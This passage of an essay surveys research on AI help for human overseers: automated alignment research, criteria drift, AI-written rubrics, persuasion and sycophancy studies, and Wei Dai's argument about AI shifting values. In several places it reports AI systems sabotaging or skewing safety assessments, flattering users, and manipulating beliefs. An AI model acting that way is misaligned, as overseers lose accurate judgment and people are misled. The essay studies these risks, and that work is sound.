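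Carlsmith held that much alignment research is normal science. An experiment designed to make a model behave deceptively either succeeds or fails, and other researchers can repeat it. He therefore expected that people could automate this part first, then use the resulting labour to study how to check the conceptual part. He aimed only for AI that matches the best human researchers, because its work would be easier to evaluate than work far beyond theirs. He thought there was "a real shot" at this, but listed many ways it could fail.

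He also distinguished checking a piece of work from checking the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still ask whether its authors are reputable. Similarly, people can train an AI on problems of one level of difficulty and test it on harder problems they can still check. If it stays reliable, they have some reason to trust it on problems too hard for them to check. Carlsmith doubted that debate or splitting up the work would always let people evaluate work beyond their own ability. A large team of average crowd workers, for example, would probably fail to evaluate new work in string theory however well the AI systems argued.

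Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute made the main case against plans of this type in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They argued that automated research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if no AI was trying to sabotage it. The difficulty lies in tasks that have no clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge. Experimental research includes such tasks because nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so researchers test substitutes and have to judge how much the results mean.

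Bowkis and colleagues expected training on human approval to make this worse, because the mistakes that remain are those reviewers are least likely to catch. If a reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and a model makes 50 of each, she catches 50 of the 100. If training then removes exactly the errors she would have caught, the model will make 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones, and she will catch 9 of them. The model makes half as many errors, but the share she catches falls from 50% to 18%.

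They also worried about how people combine evidence. If ten independent tests would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if the tests share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten would miss the model if it were false, the chance is at least 5%. AI researchers built from the same model are likely to share assumptions. Scientists usually recover from such mistakes by trying again, as physicists did after most had wrongly accepted that light travels through an ether. But after a mistaken assessment of a very powerful model, there might be no second attempt, as Carlsmith also recognised.

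Chen and colleagues answered this objection by saying that they used a benchmark, not a fallible person's judgment, to determine whether a method worked. They accepted that their results might not extend to research without such a test, and that new or rare failures may have no benchmark. Carlsmith would reply that agents can first improve the checking methods on problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues would ask how anybody knows that those methods keep working on problems without known answers. Experiments can show that reliability carries over from one checkable task to another, but extending that result to tasks people can't check requires an argument for why reliability should carry over again.

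### Did any of these studies test values?

The experiments have one feature in common that limits what they can show. Somebody had fixed the right answer before the help began.

| Study | Who judged | Who held the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | Language models | Compilers of question sets such as TruthfulQA |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people, and language models | Experts who checked claims against journal articles |
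| Liu and colleagues | 369 people | The authors of the detective stories |
| Chen and colleagues | Benchmarks, some of them scored by language models | The people who wrote and chose the benchmarks |

A rise in accuracy in these studies counts as an improvement in judgment under the test that separates judgment from values, because the answer key shows that the new verdicts are better. None of the studies recorded anything that could show an improvement in values.

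The judges in the study of COVID-19 claims were judging facts, even though they disagreed strongly at the start. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less of the virus than surgical masks do, which experiments can settle. Rahman and colleagues did not ask whether a government should make people wear masks, which also depends on how much weight to give to freedom and to health.

The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used contain value judgments, because somebody had to decide which personal information a model should keep private and which descriptions of men and women count as biased. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together, the researchers also had to decide how to trade one against another, and they rejected any method that made any of the failures significantly worse. People made these choices beforehand and the agents worked within them, so a higher score can't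 show whether the choices were right.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) comes closest to a counterexample, since it reports debates on subjective and moral questions, which have no answer key. The judge was a language model, and its prior beliefs strongly affected the outcome. Researchers can learn from such debates which side persuades the judge, and whether a debater argues better for a position it already favours. But without an answer key, they can't tell whether the judge was right to change its mind.

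Anybody who tried to repeat Liu and colleagues' analysis on a moral question would face the same difficulty. Every story in their study had a known culprit, so they could report that judges who relied on physical evidence did better than the rest. If the overseer asked a hundred people whether her benefit policy was fair, she could sort their explanations by the kind of reason they gave, but without a list of correct verdicts she could not tell which kind to trust.

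## Whether AI help changes what an overseer values

Ashby's planners choose what they want before the machine searches. This order let Ashby count the planners' selection separately from the machine's. It also lets an overseer think of an AI system as a power tool, since she expects that using it won't change what she wants. But people who write criteria for AI systems often revise those criteria during the search, and an assistant that helps with the revision may also affect what they want.

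### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine people who build products with language models. The standard task was to check the work of a model that picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. An assistant based on GPT-4 suggested criteria for a good answer. The participants edited these criteria, then graded answers as good or bad while the assistant wrote automatic tests to match their grades.

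The participants needed criteria to grade answers, but grading also showed them what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another was unsure whether the model could list Nike when the tweet said only "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

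The models in this study are now old, but the finding is about people. Nobody in the study worked without the assistant, so we can't tell from it how much of the drift the assistant caused. Some drift happens without AI, since teachers revise their marking schemes as they read more of their students' work. Each participant also had at most 40 minutes, but Shankar and colleagues doubted that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to whatever answers the model gave.

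### Discovery, construction and influence

A participant may relax the rule about proper nouns for one of three reasons. He may have wanted useful lists all along and discovered that his rule was too strict. He may have had no view about mixed lists until he saw one, and formed a view on the spot. Or the model's usual answers may have led him to expect less, which would be what Ashby called lowering the standards.

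The participant may not be able to tell which of these happened. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised that the assistant's suggestions matched the criteria they wanted. They would report this if the assistant had discovered their criteria, but they might also report it if they had come to want whatever it suggested. Other evidence could help distinguish the three.

| Explanation | Does the new criterion fit earlier choices? | Does it depend on the examples shown? | Does it follow the assistant's slant? |
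|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Yes, better than the old one | Little | No |
| Construction | No better than the old one | Often | No |
| Influence | No better than the old one | Perhaps | Yes |

The explanations can overlap, because an assistant may push a person towards a criterion she already held. *InDecision*, a tool for developing decision criteria, could produce all three effects. *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (2025) describes how a language model generates options that challenge the user's stated criteria, including awkward edge cases. The user picks among them, and the tool proposes up to six criteria that might explain her picks better than the ones she stated. She can then rank, delete or add to these. The proposed criteria may reveal what she already cared about, but the model determined which options she could pick from.

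### When AI drafts the criteria

Shankar and colleagues also compared their assistant with an automatic system that chose criteria without human help. On a product-description task, the automatic system produced nine tests that caught 49% of the bad descriptions. The assistant, using criteria chosen by people, caught 73% with four tests and the same rate of false alarms. The automatic system had written tests for things people did not necessarily care about.

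Later work on rubrics has found similar gaps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that replacing AI-written rubrics with human ones raised the accuracy of AI judges by an average of 27% on 1,147 difficult comparisons. It also reports that one model's rubrics are consistent with each other but differ considerably from those of other models. An overseer who accepts a draft may therefore be accepting the tendencies of the model she asked.

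AI edits to a human rubric can also cause problems. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that adding concrete examples to criteria improved agreement between AI and human graders by a few percentage points, while letting a model expand the wording reduced it by 15% to 20%. *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026) reports that having AI clarify rubrics made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people. Someone who saw only the judges' agreement with one another might think the rubric now expressed her criterion better.

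Drafts written by AI also tend to miss considerations that nobody has mentioned. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared criteria from experts, ordinary users and language models, and found that the models' criteria were often generic and tied to the wording of the prompt or the answer. A model asked to draft the overseer's benefit policy might add sensible criteria about speed and privacy but leave out claimants who can't use the online form.

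The usual remedy is human review. *Rubricon* (2026) presents an automatic method for writing rubrics and recommends that experts always review the results. Teachers in *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces* (2026) similarly liked AI drafts as a starting point but wanted to define the learning goals and select the criteria themselves.

But a reviewer who sees the draft first may not judge it independently. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, gave crowdworkers AI suggestions for labelling tasks that had several plausible answers. The workers did not finish faster, but they felt more confident. They also adopted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. Language models evaluated against these labels scored higher. If an overseer's criteria shift towards her assistant's suggestions in the same way, the assistant will seem to serve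 her better even if its work has not changed.

### Evidence of influence

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others wrote with a GPT-3-based assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

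People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Both assistants shifted opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations, in opposite directions, so the shift came from the slant and not just from having an assistant. Few people noticed the slant, with 10% calling the suggestions unbalanced when the assistant shared their view and 30% when it opposed their view.

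Jakesch and colleagues asked participants only after the task what they had believed before it, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. These recollections also varied with the assistant, by 14% of a standard deviation. A person's own account of whether she discovered a view or acquired it may therefore be unreliable, because her memory of what she used to think may have changed too.

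An assistant can also influence people by flattering and agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on advice about personal conflicts. People who used a sycophantic model were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often than a non-sycophantic one did. Someone who hears only her own side may still believe that people should apologise when they are wrong, but mistakenly conclude that she has nothing to apologise for. The experiments measured intentions, which such an error of judgment could change, so they don't establish that anybody's values changed.

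The largest experiments are in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere first circulated the paper in June. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters, with cash prizes for the best. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more.

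The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much it changed opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

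In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also found no detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

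None of this shows a change in anyone's final criterion. Support for a policy depends on beliefs about its results as well as on values, and the AI persuaders were told to provide information. A man who cares about crime may switch to supporting a policy because he now thinks it reduces crime. A donor may give more after hearing what a pound buys without caring more about children. The fading is also more typical of a passing impression than of a new value. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI changed people's moral stance, which comes closer to values, but a moral stance can rest on factual beliefs too. The experiments don't show whether regular conversations over several years would have a larger effect.

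### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued in a 2018 post, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, that an overseer's values may fail her even if nobody tries to influence them. The Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page lists it with his other posts on the subject.

Dai started from two known weaknesses of machine learning. A program trained to recognise animals in daytime photographs may fail on photographs taken at night. Anyone who searches for images that fool the program can also usually find some, even among images that look ordinary to a person. Dai saw no reason why human values should be free of similar weaknesses. People developed their values under particular conditions, and their reactions may make sense only in or near those conditions.

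AI could take people outside those conditions even while trying to help. It could give them power faster than they develop morally. It could offer options that part of their motivation can't resist, as social media already does for some people. At their request, it could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. And in searching for whatever people like most, it could find things they are mistaken to like, much as strong selection finds the errors in a proxy.

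An overseer's verdicts can become less reliable when the mix of cases changes, even if her values stay the same and she is no more careless. Suppose, to use invented figures, that her quick verdicts match what she would decide after a month's thought 95% of the time in familiar cases and 50% of the time in unfamiliar ones. In an ordinary year she decides 100 cases, 10 of them unfamiliar, and about 90% of her verdicts match. With AI help she decides 1,000 cases, 900 of them unfamiliar, and about 55% match, because her quick reactions are poor guides in most of them.

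Dai's post also covers deliberate manipulation, where he thought attackers would have an advantage. An AI system trying to change a person's values can easily check whether it has succeeded, but a system defending her has to distinguish manipulation from useful argument, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. She could block all outside messages, but this would also cut her off from discussions that might improve her values.

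One objection is that people can also reason explicitly. Such reasoning has worked in conditions very different from those of early humans, and it may help people recognise when their intuitions no longer apply. Dai accepted that reasoning and intuition can check each other, but noted that both can be wrong in the same direction, and that people sometimes trust one enough to override the other. He doubted that this protection would hold against systems much better at persuasion than people are. Another critic thought reflection was more dangerous than intuition, since a grand theory may persuade people, against their instincts, that they should kill a whole class of their neighbours.

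A deeper objection is that a person's values can't be mistaken if they are the standard. Dai replied that if a person's reactions to a strange situation are more or less random, it seems wrong to call them the person's real values and maximise them. This reply assumes only that the person has no settled view about such situations, which moral realists and anti-realists could both accept.

The argument rests mostly on the analogy with machine learning, and nobody has tested it on people whose power has greatly increased. Contraceptives are a partial parallel because they put old desires in new conditions, but most people who use them approve of the result.

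### The case that AI help improves values

Even without AI, people get their values partly from parents, advertisers, politicians and friends, many of whom have their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whether AI persuasion leaves people better or worse informed depends on what it replaces, and that much political advocacy is selective or misleading. In their experiments, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders did, and others made far less accurate ones.

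There is some evidence that AI help can leave people better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and other research in which such conversations raised political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. But they also cite a 2026 paper in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so the benefit depends on how people use the system.

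AI systems can also raise considerations that a person has overlooked. The non-sycophantic model in the study of personal conflicts mentioned the other person's perspective more often. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that updates its criteria as it finds new errors. It added criteria about evidence, practicality and attempts to game the rubric. *iRULER* (2026) describes a writing tool that gives feedback on people's rubrics as well as their texts. An overseer with a similar tool might have realized that some claimants can't use the online form before any of them had to write to her.

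An assistant could also help the overseer be more consistent by comparing her thousands of past decisions, finding pairs that conflict and asking her which decision in each pair she wants to keep. Rawls recommended this method, but the assistant would let her apply it to far more cases than she could remember.

But whoever proposes the solutions to these conflicts has some power over the outcome. Suppose she has ten conflicts with two solutions each, and on her own would be equally likely to choose either one. If a suggestion raises the chance that she picks the suggested solution from 50% to 60%, the same ten-point difference as between Jakesch and colleagues' groups, she will accept about six suggestions instead of five. The chance that she accepts all ten rises from about 0.1% to 0.6%. Her final views will be consistent whichever solutions she picks, so we can't tell from their consistency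 how much the assistant influenced them.

### A study that could separate them

Researchers could test this on people who decide benefit claims, by measuring how they weigh paying quickly against paying more of the people entitled to money. Each question would describe a rule's consequences and ask the participant whether to adopt it. For example, a rule might delay every payment by one day but get money to ten more of every hundred people entitled to it. Because the question states the consequences, her answer would depend less on what she believes the rule would do and more on how she weighs its effects. From many such answers, the researchers could estimate the longest delay she would accept to reach those ten additional people.

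They would assign participants at random to one of four groups. The results below are invented.

| Group | Longest delay accepted, in days |
|---|---|
| No help | 1.0 |
| Leaflet with the facts about claimants | 1.3 |
| Assistant slanted towards speed | 1.2 |
| Assistant slanted towards reach | 1.6 |

If the two slants are equally strong, the slant's influence is half the difference between the last two groups, or 0.2 days in either direction. These groups average 1.4 days, which is 0.4 more than the group with no help. The leaflet accounts for 0.3 of this, so most of the common shift would come from facts that people could have read. If the leaflet explains that claimants without money skip meals, it has improved the judgment of people who already cared about hunger.

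To tell discovery from construction, the researchers would need decisions from before the study, such as the participants' past rulings on appeals. If those rulings fit a delay of 1.4 days better than one of 1.0, the help brought out a criterion the participants were already using. If the rulings fit no particular figure, and the participants' answers depend on the order in which they saw the cases, they probably constructed their criterion during the study.

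Asking people about their values beforehand may also make them less likely to change those values, as Jakesch and colleagues feared. The researchers could therefore ask only half of each group beforehand. If the two halves gave the same answers afterwards, the early questions did not affect the answers.

A later survey without the assistant would show whether any change lasted, but a simple comparison would need about 390 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. If the shift faded to 14% of its original size, as the AI's effect on policy opinions did, the comparison would need about 20,000 per group. Asking each person about many cases and comparing her answers with her earlier ones would reduce this number.

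The same study could test part of Dai's argument by including cases less and less like those the participants have already decided. The researchers would ask about each case twice, in different words, several days apart. If participants give the same answer both times in 95% of familiar cases but in little more than half of strange ones, they have no stable criterion for the strange ones, and an assistant that acted on those answers would be acting largely on chance. No ethical experiment could give participants as much power as Dai had in mind, so the study could test his argument only for lesser amounts of power.

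Finally, the researchers could tell participants about the slant and let them keep or undo the change. The assistant would already have influenced them by then, so their choices would be more informative if they had written down, before the study, which kinds of change they would accept. A participant might accept a change that came from learning a new fact but refuse one that came from hearing the same suggestion twenty times. The researchers could then check each participant's change against the standard she had set beforehand.
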